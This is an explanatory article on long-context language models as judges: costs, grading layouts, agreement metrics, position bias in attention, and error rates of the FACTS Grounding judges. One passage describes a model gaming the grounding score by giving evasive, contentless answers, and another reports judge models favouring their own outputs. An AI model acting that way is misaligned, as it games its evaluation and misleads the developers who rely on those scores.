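# Long-context language models as judges of long answers, conversations and document collections

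## What a long-context judge is and how it is set up

A judge is a language model that scores, compares or checks another model's output. Developers use judges on work that no simple automatic test can grade, such as research reports, advice or summaries of court files. A long-context judge receives an entire long answer, long conversation or large set of sources in one prompt. The candidate answer is the text being judged, and its source documents are the texts it is supposed to be based on. An answer is grounded if its source documents support every factual claim in it.

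Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, trace the practice to MT-Bench, a 2023 test in which researchers compared models' verdicts on short chat answers with human verdicts. Most later tests of judges also used short answers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, measured the candidate answers in seven such benchmarks and found average lengths between 94 and 446 tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word, so the longest of these averages is about a page. The texts in their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, average about 9,250 tokens.

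Human grading is slow at that length. A 10,000-token report is about 7,500 words, which takes half an hour to read at an ordinary pace, before the grader checks any sources. Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for expert labels on 640 long reports, or roughly $3.50 each. A developer could afford that once, but comparing twenty versions of a model requires new labels for each version's reports within days. Feeding Chen's 640 reports, about 6.5 million tokens, to Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $26 at the list price of $4 per million tokens in Anthropic's *Models overview*, excluding the charge for the judge's output. The difference in speed is even larger. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 models in five weeks.

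Long inputs became possible as the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, grew. The standard version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens when OpenAI released it in March 2023. A judge with a window that size could read a two-page answer but not the reports behind it. All four current Claude models that Anthropic lists, including the cheapest, have windows of a million tokens. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for that model, of which at most 922,000 can be input. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis* (Levytam, 2026) reports a window of a million tokens for Google's November release.

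How many English words fit in a million tokens depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Google estimates that 100 tokens equal 60 to 80 English words. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* equates a million tokens to roughly 555,000 words for the company's newer models and 750,000 for its older ones, so the same text takes about 35% more tokens on a newer Claude. Models also don't use every part of a full window equally well. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) gives the model's score on a long-context test as 91.8% in the 128,000-token setting and 54.0% at a million tokens.

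### Three grading jobs

Chen and colleagues describe any judge as a function with two inputs, an instruction and the content to be judged. The instruction contains the question that the candidate answer responds to, the form of verdict wanted, and any extra guidance. The judge outputs a verdict, usually with a written explanation, and a program extracts the verdict from the text. Long-context judges do three jobs within this scheme, and different material makes up most of the prompt in each.

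When a judge grades a long answer, most of its input is the answer itself. The judge receives the original question and, say, a 10,000-token report, and returns one or more scores. Some of the qualities it must assess can only be seen in the whole document. Chen and colleagues name overall organization, consistency between sections, and coverage and depth across subtopics. A grader that saw one section at a time could not tell that sections 2 and 9 give different figures for the same thing.

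The judge receives a long conversation as a transcript of the user's messages, the model's replies and sometimes the results of searches or programs that the model ran. It may give a verdict on the whole conversation or list the turns where something went wrong. A typical question is whether the model's reply at turn 40 still follows a restriction that the user set at turn 3.

When a judge checks an answer against many documents, the answer is short and the sources are long. The judge either labels the answer as grounded or not, or lists the claims it could not find in the sources. A correct statement that appears nowhere in the sources still makes the answer ungrounded. FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, uses this task with a single document.

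In such checks, a judge can mistakenly approve a faulty answer (a false pass) or flag a sound answer or claim as faulty (a false alarm). When developers use the verdicts to train another model, the judge is a reward model, and its false passes reward the other model for faulty answers.

### Prompt layouts and their size

Suppose a charity gives a model twenty reports on road safety, totaling 40,000 tokens, and asks how five cities cut traffic deaths. The model writes a 2,000-token answer. A developer who wants a judge to grade the answer can choose between different layouts.

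In pointwise judging, the judge receives this one answer and gives it a score, perhaps from 1 to 5, or a label. In pairwise judging, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one. In listwise judging, it ranks several answers at once. In all three, the developer can also give the judge a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. For the charity's question, a rubric might require the main measure taken in each city, figures that match the reports, and a mention of any point where the reports conflict. The developer can also add a reference answer, which is a known good answer for comparison, such as one a road-safety expert wrote from the same reports.

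The table gives the input size for each layout, assuming 500 tokens for the question and instructions, 500 for the rubric and 2,000 for the reference answer. The last column is the total for grading five rival answers of equal length.

| Layout | Tokens in one prompt | Tokens to grade five answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pointwise, without the sources | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| Pointwise, with the sources | 42,500 | 212,500 |
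| Pointwise, with sources, rubric and reference answer | 45,000 | 225,000 |
| Pairwise, with the sources | 44,500 | 890,000 |
| Listwise, with the sources | 50,500 | 50,500 |

The sources make up 94% of the pointwise prompt, so a rubric and a reference answer add little to the cost. The pairwise total is large because five answers form ten pairs, and a careful developer runs each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. This guards against answer-order bias, a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of its position. Chen and colleagues run every pair in both orders and average the results.

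The layouts also provide different information. A pairwise verdict identifies the better of two answers but doesn't show whether either is grounded, since a judge can correctly prefer the less faulty of two bad answers. Pointwise scores can indicate whether each answer is grounded, but they are coarse, and a judge may give four of the five answers a 4. Listwise judging takes the least compute to produce a ranking, but the judge has to keep five similar texts apart while comparing each with the reports.

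All of these prompts would fit in a current context window several times over, but longer prompts can cost more per token. OpenAI doubles the input price for GPT-6 Astra on any prompt above 272,000 tokens, and the charity's question would exceed that threshold if it came with seven times as many reports.

### One prompt or many small checks

Before context windows grew, a judge could not read 40,000 tokens of sources, so researchers split the answer into pieces and checked each one. Sewon Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FActScore. They had models write short biographies, broke each biography into "atomic facts" (statements that carry one piece of information each), and checked every fact against Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% when people did the checking. In an automatic version, a program retrieves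 Wikipedia passages for each fact and a language model decides whether they support it. The best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human-based scores.

Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method in 2024 with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator). A language model splits the answer into facts and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, such as by replacing "he" with a name. It drops facts irrelevant to the question, searches Google for the rest, and decides whether the results support each one. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE's verdicts matched those of paid human raters 72% of the time. Wei and colleagues then examined 100 of the disagreements themselves and judged SAFE correct in 76. The raters were crowd workers, so the 72% agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with specialists would be.

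FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score 100% by writing one safe sentence. Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall and combined it with precision into one score. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, the number of facts a reader would want, and is capped at 1. It counts all supported facts equally, regardless of their importance. An answer to the charity's question could leave out one of the five cities and still reach K with facts about the other four.

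Claim-by-claim checking has advantages over a single long prompt because each check is short and each verdict points to a particular sentence that a person can look up. But if splitting the answer into claims drops a qualification such as "in the first year", the judge may flag a claim the answer never made. If the retrieval step misses the right passage, a sound claim looks unsupported. Checking claims one at a time also cannot catch true statements that are misleading together. A judge that reads everything at once can in principle notice omissions, contradictions and slanted selection, provided it uses everything it reads.

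Cost does not settle the choice. If the charity's answer splits into 80 claims, and the developer checks each with 500 tokens of instructions and 1,500 tokens of retrieved passages, the input comes to about 165,000 tokens, including the splitting step. That is nearly four times the 42,500 tokens of the single prompt. The developer could instead give the judge all the sources with every claim, which removes the retrieval errors but takes about 3.2 million tokens. At OpenAI's list price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million tokens, that is about $32 for one answer, against 43 cents for the single prompt. Caching the repeated sources cuts the $32 to about $4, because OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text.

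### How researchers test a judge

Researchers can test a judge on items for which they already know the right verdict. They can get that verdict from human graders, or create it by inserting an error into a sound text (a planted error) and checking whether the judge finds it. They can also test the judge's consistency without knowing the right verdict, by repeating a prompt or swapping the order of two answers.

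The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the known one. This works less well for scores from 1 to 5, since a strict grader and a generous one may give different scores but agree about which answers are better. Chen and colleagues therefore turn scores into preferences. They take every pair of answers to the same question and check whether the judge and the expert order the pair the same way. If an expert gives three reports 4, 3 and 3 and the judge gives them 5, 4 and 2, the judge is right on two pairs and wrong on the third, because the expert rated the second and third reports equally. On a test with many ties, a judge that guesses will therefore score below 50%.

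A judge that gives consistent verdicts may still be wrong. Norman and colleagues ran 16 judges repeatedly on the same short answers and also swapped the answer order. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost identical verdicts from run to run (a reliability of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Yet both repeated the same bias each time, with their rates of choosing the answer in one position 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split.

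Raw agreement is misleading when most items are sound, as they usually are when a good model wrote them. For example, four imaginary judges might each assess 1,000 answers, of which 900 are sound and 100 are faulty.

| Judge | False passes | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 50% | 0.47 | 0.00 |
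| Flags one in ten at random | 90 | 90 | 82.0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Lenient | 70 | 18 | 91.2% | 64% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Strict | 40 | 90 | 87.0% | 75% | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The judge that approves everything has higher accuracy than the strict judge, which finds 60 of the 100 faults, but it ranks below the strict judge on the other three measures.

Balanced accuracy is the mean of accuracy on sound items and accuracy on faulty items. The strict judge gets 90% of the sound answers and 60% of the faulty ones right, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. A judge that ignores the content of the answers scores 50%, whatever the mix of sound and faulty answers.

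Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which stops the more common class from dominating. For the faulty class, F1 is twice the product of precision (the share of flagged answers that are faulty) and recall (the share of faulty answers that the judge flags), divided by their sum. The strict judge flags 150 answers, 60 of which are faulty, so its precision is 40%, its recall 60% and its F1 0.48. Its F1 for the sound class is 0.93.

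Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The strict judge approves 85% of the answers, and 90% are sound. Random verdicts in those proportions would match on 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of items. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.78) / 0.22, or 0.41.

Only balanced accuracy stays the same when the mix of sound and faulty answers changes. If the strict judge grades 500 sound and 500 faulty answers, and its error rate on each kind is unchanged, its balanced accuracy is still 75%, but its kappa rises to 0.50 and its macro-F1 to 0.74. Kappas from two test sets with different shares of faulty answers are therefore not directly comparable.

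Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa on real data. Norman and colleagues found that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48. Ties are a likelier cause of this gap than the benchmark's balanced labels, which they cite. Their raw figure leaves out the pairs that human raters called even, while their kappa appears to include them. Without ties, and with the remaining verdicts split evenly between the two answers, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. They say balanced labels raise chance agreement, but under their own formula lopsided labels raise it, as in the table above.

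## Why length should make judging harder

The advantages of a single long prompt over claim-by-claim checks depend on whether the judge uses everything it reads. Theoretical work on transformers, the design behind most language models, gives reasons to doubt that it will. A verdict on a long answer also depends on many passages at once, and small error rates add up when one verdict covers many claims.

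### How attention spreads over a long input

A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with information from other tokens. The model gives each of those tokens a relevance score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all visible tokens

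Even an irrelevant token gets a small share of attention, so a longer input leaves less for the relevant ones. Suppose one token's attention score is 6.9 points higher than those of all the others, which score equally. It gets half the attention in a 1,000-token input but only 1% in a 100,000-token input. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proves that the relevant token's share tends to zero as the input grows if its lead stays fixed. The share stays constant only if the lead grows with the logarithm of the input's length, from 6.9 to 11.5 in this example.

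The proof applies to ordinary softmax, and some other designs avoid the problem. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyzes a variant that gives low-scoring tokens exactly zero attention, so it can keep attention on a few relevant tokens at any length. *DashAttention* (2026) proves a similar result for softmax applied only to the highest-scoring tokens. An ordinary transformer can also learn to score relevant tokens further above the rest. The theory therefore predicts a gradual loss as length grows, rather than a specific length at which judges fail. The loss should be worst when the relevant passage scores only slightly higher than the others, as in the charity's twenty reports, where many passages give accident figures for different cities.

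A token's position also affects how much influence it has. Most language models use causal masking, so each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. If each of three tokens divides its attention equally among every token it can draw on, the third token is an equal mix of all three after one layer. After two layers, 61% of it comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third, because the second and third tokens already contained some of the first after one layer. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that in a model made only of attention layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added.

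In real models, the first token doesn't end up with all the influence. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) explains this with residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output so that a token keeps part of its own content. The model starts writing from the last token of the prompt, so residual connections favor recent text. Position encodings, which supply information about word order, often favor recent text too, by lowering the scores of distant tokens. The combined result is often a U-shaped curve, with the most influence at the two ends of the input. Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their predicted curves with measured ones in 30 pairings of a model and a text collection. The average distance between predicted and measured curves was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.62 for a theory without residual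 connections.

It is less clear whether training can remove the U-shape. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found it in a 24-layer network with random weights, with or without position encodings, and it persisted after standard training. But in Wu and colleagues' small trained networks, accuracy dipped in the middle only when the training data put the answers at the two ends. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper also titled *Lost in the Middle*, attribute the dip to the mix of retrieval tasks a model learns from. If they are right, developers can reduce it with different data, and Chowdhury does not claim that it is insurmountable. Both 2026 theories concern how much each token influences the output, which is not the same as accuracy, and were tested on inputs of at most about 2,000 tokens.

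The best-known evidence on accuracy is older. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 real Google queries, each accompanied by 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, and varied the position of the only passage that contained the answer. With 20 passages, about 3,000 tokens in all, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. With no passages, it scored 56.1%, which was better than when the right passage came tenth. The effect of position was much smaller for Claude-1.3, whose accuracy stayed between 55.9% and 60.1%.

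Later tests did not always find the U-shape. *HELMET* (2024) extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and often did better with the middle than with the start. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (Veseli, Chibane and colleagues, 2025) found that the dip in the middle was strongest when the input filled no more than half the context window. In fuller windows, the advantage of the start faded and models favored the end. If this holds for current models, the charity's 42,500-token prompt, which fills about 4% of a million-token window, is in the range where the dip is strongest.

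Newer models still show the dip. *General Decision Models* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, much as a judge chooses between "grounded" and "not grounded". All three were least accurate when the evidence was near the middle, even in inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Restricting the output to a few options did not help. On another test, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000.

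This work predicts that a judge's accuracy will change with where the relevant passage lies in a long input (a source-position effect). If the sources come first and the candidate answer last, the judge should wrongly flag more claims whose support is deep inside the sources, and miss more contradictions there. Answer-order bias in pairwise judges is a related problem.

### Finding a sentence and judging an answer

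Developers used to demonstrate long context windows with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find one sentence hidden in a long text. *RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) showed that this test is weak evidence of how well a model handles long inputs. Its 13 artificial tasks include finding several hidden items, following a chain of variables that refer to one another, and listing the most common words in the input. The 17 models tested were nearly perfect on the needle-in-a-haystack test, but most did much worse on RULER as the input grew. GPT-4's average fell from 96.6% at 4,000 tokens to 81.2% at 128,000, and Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 96.5% to 66.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost only about two points.

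Some of the errors would be serious in a judge. When Hsieh and colleagues asked the model Yi-34B for eight items instead of one, its score dropped by about 15 points. As they added irrelevant paragraphs to a question-answering task, the model's accuracy fell toward its level with no text, and some of its answers matched those it gave from memory. A judge that relies on memory in this way will approve a claim because it is true, even if the sources never mention it.

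RULER's questions often share words with the passage that answers them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes that overlap. In one item, a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must say which character has been to Dresden. It has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, because the text doesn't contain the city's name. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Judges face the same difficulty when a candidate answer paraphrases its sources or draws a conclusion from them.

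Frontier models have improved a great deal since then. By October 2026, *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) described RULER as "largely saturated for frontier models". The same paper lists OOLONG-synth as a test they have not yet saturated. In that test, a model must classify many small items in a long document and answer questions about totals across all of them. Small models still struggle even with NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B scores 30.6% on it at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000, according to *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026). A developer who picks a small judge to save money may therefore get one that reads long sources badly.

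Judging is closer to OOLONG-synth than to finding a needle. To confirm a claim, a judge needs to find one supporting passage and can then stop. To reject a claim as unsupported, it has to establish that no passage anywhere in the sources supports it. (A judge that never sees the sources can do neither.)

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, compared asking models for any one match in a long text with asking for every match. They gave models lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for a run of words that met certain conditions, such as containing particular letters. In a second version, they asked for all such runs. Each list contained exactly one, so the correct answer was the same in both versions. Most of the models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were much less accurate on the second version,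 but Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. Lists of random words are also very different from reports, where headings and topics help a reader decide where to look.

Results on ordinary documents are similar, but the effects are smaller. In *Beyond Context Length*, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026) assembled 6,550 questions on texts of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and recorded where the evidence for each answer lay. Within each task, they compared texts at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length. Models scored about 1.1 percentage points lower on the longer texts when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points lower when it was scattered. The abstract's claim that performance "degrades sharply" with scattered evidence is a strong description of a two-point drop. The amount and spread of evidence together made a larger difference. Questions that needed little evidence from a small area scored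 about 6.5 points higher, relative to the average for their task, than questions that needed a lot of evidence from all over the text.

These figures probably understate the problem for judges in one respect, because the median question in Qin and colleagues' set relied on 0.66% of the text, whereas a judge checking a 50-claim answer may need passages from most of the sources. On the other hand, they tested smaller models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and stronger ones may lose less. Their comparison is also observational, so the questions with scattered evidence may have been harder for other reasons.

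Larger losses appear when a question requires facts from several documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), Qwen3 Coder 480B combined facts across documents with 93.1% accuracy at 32,000 tokens and 60.7% at 200,000. At 200,000 tokens it still scored 81.7% on grounding, so simpler questions alone would not have revealed the problem. This suggests that as length grows, judges will lose more accuracy when they assess coverage, consistency or conflicts between sources than when they look up a single figure.

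### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing verdicts

Long answers would be hard to judge even if judges read every source equally well. Under the strict definition of grounded, one unsupported claim fails the whole answer, and so does one false alarm. Suppose an answer contains n claims, all of them sound, and the judge wrongly flags each with probability f. The chance that this flawless answer passes is

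(1 − f)^n

If a judge wrongly flags 1% of sound claims (f = 0.01), a flawless answer of 50 claims passes about 61% of the time, and one of 200 claims about 13% of the time. For 90% of flawless 200-claim answers to pass, the judge could wrongly flag only about one in 1,900 sound claims.

Now suppose that one of the n claims is unsupported and that the judge catches it with probability d. The judge rejects the answer if it flags that claim or any of the others, so the chance of rejection is

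1 − (1 − d)(1 − f)^(n − 1)

The table uses f = 0.01 and d = 0.8. On single claims, this judge has a balanced accuracy of 89.5%.

| Claims in the answer | Flawless answers passed | Answers with one unsupported claim rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| 50 | 61% | 88% | 74% |
| 200 | 13% | 97% | 55% |

The judge rejects more faulty answers as answers get longer, but only because it rejects nearly every answer. At 200 claims, it rejects 97% of faulty answers. It still finds the real fault in 80% of them, and it rejects the other 17% only because it wrongly flags sound claims. At that length, its verdicts on whole answers are barely better than chance.

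Both formulas assume that errors are independent, but real errors probably cluster. For example, a judge that misreads one report may flag every claim that rests on it. At the same 1% error rate per claim, if the judge always got claims right or wrong in blocks of ten, a flawless 50-claim answer would pass 95% of the time and a flawless 200-claim answer 82%. If the judge got all the claims in an answer right or wrong together, 99% of flawless answers would pass at any length. The figures that assume independence are therefore closer to a worst case for a given f.

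Clustering also makes false alarms harder to reduce. A developer can reduce random ones by running the judge several times and taking a majority vote, but this doesn't help if the judge misreads the same passage in the same way each time.

The false-alarm rate may also rise with the length of the sources, for the reasons given earlier. If longer sources raised it from 1% to 2%, the pass rate for flawless 50-claim answers would fall from 61% to 36%. Researchers can separate the effect of longer sources from the effect of more claims by varying one at a time. Problems with attention should appear when the sources get longer, even if the answer makes only one claim, while adding claims should lower the pass rate for flawless answers even if the sources are short.

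Averaged scores, such as the share of claims that the sources support, avoid the collapse. An answer with one unsupported claim in 50 still scores 98%, and an answer with one in 200 scores 99.5%. Averaged scores are useful for comparing two models over hundreds of answers, but they can hide a single serious error. The judge in the table would give a flawless 50-claim answer 99% on average, and one with a single unsupported claim 97.4%. Random false alarms alone move a score by about 1.4 points, so the two answers can't be reliably told apart from a single score.

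A developer could compromise by allowing one flagged claim per answer. For 50-claim answers, this would raise the pass rate from 61% to 91% for flawless answers, but also from 12% to 67% for answers with one unsupported claim.

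## Agreement with human raters on answers based on one document

Google applies the all-or-nothing rule in FACTS Grounding, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by how often a given document fully supports their answers. Google researchers have compared the leaderboard's judges with human raters twice, and published enough detail to calculate how often each judge passed a faulty answer or flagged a sound one. Both kinds of error were common, even though most of the documents were a few pages long.

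### How FACTS Grounding works

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the benchmark. Hired raters wrote 1,719 tasks, each consisting of a document from the web, a request about it, and an instruction to use only that document. One task asks for a summary of three kinds of complications from a French study of pregnancies in women aged 40 and over. The documents run to 32,000 tokens but average 2,500, or about four pages. The raters were told to avoid requests that needed expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, which also makes the judges' work easier.

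A judge reads the document, the request and the candidate answer, and labels the answer accurate or inaccurate. An answer is accurate if the document supports every claim that needs support, so greetings and opinions don't count against it. A model's score is the percentage of its answers that the judge labels accurate.

A model could exploit this rule by writing almost nothing. If the user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, the reply that the company "faced challenges" is grounded but useless. The three judges therefore check separately whether each answer addresses the request, and the leaderboard counts an answer as inaccurate if all three find major problems. This lowered scores by 1% to 5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The check is weak. On 450 labeled answers, the judges' best macro-F1 scores (here out of 100) were between 55 and 61, and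 each judge mislabeled 63% to 81% of the answers in one of the two classes, probably the evasive ones. Because all three judges must agree, the check removes only the worst evasive answers.

The first version used three judges: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs about 3% higher on average than those of other models, so they averaged the three judges' scores. If one judge gives its own answers 3 extra points, the average rises by only 1 point. Averaging also reduces the effect of differences in strictness, which were much larger. On the public tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 71% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, while GPT-4o passed 50% of them. But averaging can't correct mistakes that the judges share.

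### The prompt and the false passes

Jacovi and colleagues chose a prompt for each judge by testing seven templates on a private set of 402 answers with human labels. The published error rates imply 344 grounded and 62 ungrounded answers, four more than the stated total. The table shows some of the results and the score a judge would get by approving every answer.

| Judge | Template | False passes | False alarms | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
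|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | None | 100% | 0% | 84.7% | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | One verdict on the whole answer | 94% | 1% | 84.7% | 51.5 |
| GPT-4o | Label and quotation for each sentence | 53% | 12% | 82.0% | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | The same, with strict wording | 32% | 17% | 80.5% | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | Strict wording and a second check | 18% | 39% | 64.0% | 57.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Label and quotation, strict wording | 56% | 5% | 87.0% | 71.5 |
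| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sentence by sentence in one reply | 45% | 11% | 83.5% | 70.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A separate prompt for each part | 21% | 22% | 77.8% | 68.9 |

With the simplest template, GPT-4o caught four of the 62 ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged four of the grounded ones. Its accuracy was therefore 85%, the same as if it had approved every answer. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have used it despite the 58 ungrounded answers it missed.

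That template asks the judge to think step by step and then give one verdict on the whole answer. The strict template requires it to go through the answer sentence by sentence, quote a passage that fully supports each one, and label a sentence unsupported if it can't find straightforward evidence. This checks claims one by one in a single prompt, with no retrieval step that could miss the right passage. The strict template cut GPT-4o's false passes by about two-thirds, but GPT-4o then flagged 17% of the grounded answers.

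The strict wording seems to matter as well as the sentence-by-sentence format. A looser version still has the judge label each sentence but doesn't tell it to be strict. The strict version lowered the false pass rate by 13 to 21 percentage points across the three judges and raised the false alarm rate by 1 to 6 points. The two versions also differ in smaller ways, such as whether the judge quotes a near miss for an unsupported sentence, so the wording may not explain the whole effect.

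No template was best for all three judges. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had its highest macro-F1 when it classified the sentences in one reply and then gave a final verdict. With the same template, however, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o each passed 87% of the ungrounded answers. A developer who switches judges therefore needs to test the prompt again.

The best template also depends on the measure. Jacovi and colleagues used macro-F1 to choose the one-reply template for Claude, which has a balanced accuracy of 72%. Giving Claude a separate prompt for each part of the answer raises balanced accuracy to 78% because it catches many more faults, but it also doubles the false alarms. Macro-F1 penalizes the extra false alarms heavily when grounded answers outnumber ungrounded ones by more than five to one. A developer might still prefer separate prompts for medical summaries, where a missed error may do more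 harm than an unnecessary check.

The best macro-F1 scores, 69.7 to 71.5, are probably a little too high, because each comes from the best of seven templates, chosen on the same answers used to compute the score. The set also has only 62 ungrounded answers, so the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4o's 32% false-pass rate runs from about 22% to 45%.

### The 2025 judges

In December 2025, Google replaced the judges but kept the tasks. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested newer models on 320 labeled answers with a prompt from the first version and a slightly modified one. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, both with the modified prompt, because these combinations had the highest macro-F1 scores. The false passes and false alarms below follow from their published precision and recall, which imply 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers.

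| Judge | Prompt | False passes | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 on ungrounded answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | None | 100% | 0% | 78.8% | 0 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New | 51% | 17% | 75.9% | 46.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | New | 32% | 27% | 71.6% | 50.3 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | Old | 72% | 7% | 79.1% | 36.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | Old | 71% | 12% | 75.9% | 34.2 | 59.7 |
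| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Old | 85% | 1% | 80.9% | 24.7 | 56.9 |

Both chosen judges are less accurate than a judge that approves every answer would be. The most accurate judge tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro with the old prompt, passed 85% of the ungrounded answers. This is an extreme case of the problem with raw agreement that Norman and colleagues describe.

The prompt still made a large difference with GPT-5, a much stronger model. With the old prompt, GPT-5 passed 72% of the ungrounded answers, about as many as GPT-4o. The new prompt cut this to 32%, but GPT-5 then wrongly flagged nearly four times as many grounded answers. Much of the change therefore came from GPT-5 flagging more answers, grounded or not, though its balanced accuracy rose from 60% to 70%.

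The low F1 scores on ungrounded answers also matter to anyone who uses the judges to find errors, because human raters considered more than half of the answers that each judge flagged to be grounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 75 answers, of which 33 were ungrounded, and GPT-5 flagged 115, of which 46 were.

The best macro-F1 fell from 71 to 65 between the two versions, probably because the answers in the newer test set are harder to judge. Better models may make subtler mistakes. When Cheng and colleagues ran the original judges on the newer set, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 71.5 to 56.9, GPT-4o from 69.7 to 59.7 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 70.2 to 53.2. Some of this drop may come from the original scores being the best of seven, and Claude may not have had its preferred template the second time. The newer set's larger share of ungrounded answers can't explain the drop, because with unchanged error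 rates it would have raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 to about 73. The judges chosen for the newer version beat the original three on this set by 5 to 12 points.

Neither paper reports how often human raters agree with one another on these labels, so it is hard to know how much higher the judges could score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) counts a judge as human-like if the judge's agreement with people is within one standard deviation of the agreement among people. Of the 54 judges it tested on retrieval-based answers, 27 did at least that well. The FACTS judges might pass such a test too, if people often disagree about whether a document supports a sentence.

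Neither FACTS paper breaks down its judges' accuracy by document length. The documents average 2,500 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about how judges would do with 32,000 tokens, but they show that judges make many errors on short documents too.

### Small gaps on the leaderboard

The error rates make it possible to estimate how far the leaderboard compresses real differences between models. If a share g of a model's answers are grounded, and the judge has a false-alarm rate a and a false-pass rate p, the judge will pass this share of them:

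score = g(1 − a) + (1 − g)p

On average, the two current judges reject about 22% of grounded answers and accept about 42% of ungrounded ones. A model whose answers were all grounded would therefore score about 78%, and one whose answers were all ungrounded would score about 42%. If two models differed by 10 percentage points in their true share of grounded answers, the leaderboard would show a difference of about 3.6 points.

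This matters mainly if the judges make different errors on different models' answers, because errors that were the same for every model would leave the ranking unchanged, and more tasks would make it more precise. Suppose that 80% of each of two models' answers are grounded, but the judges wrongly flag 5 percentage points more of one model's grounded answers because it paraphrases more. That model would score 4 points lower despite being equally reliable. In Cheng and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9%, GPT-5 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, each with a margin of error of 2.1 points. That margin covers only chance variation in which tasks are in the set, so even a lead of 3 or 4 points could come from the judges' errors.

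The published scores suggest that error rates vary between models. OpenAI's o4 mini scored 29.3%, well below the 42% that the formula gives a model with no grounded answers. The check for evasive answers probably can't explain a gap of that size. o4 mini's faulty answers may each contain several unsupported claims, which would give the judges more chances to catch one.

Favoritism by one judge also affects the average more with two judges than with three, since 3 extra points add 1.5 instead of 1. This can benefit GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are both judges and contestants, while no Claude or Grok model is a judge.

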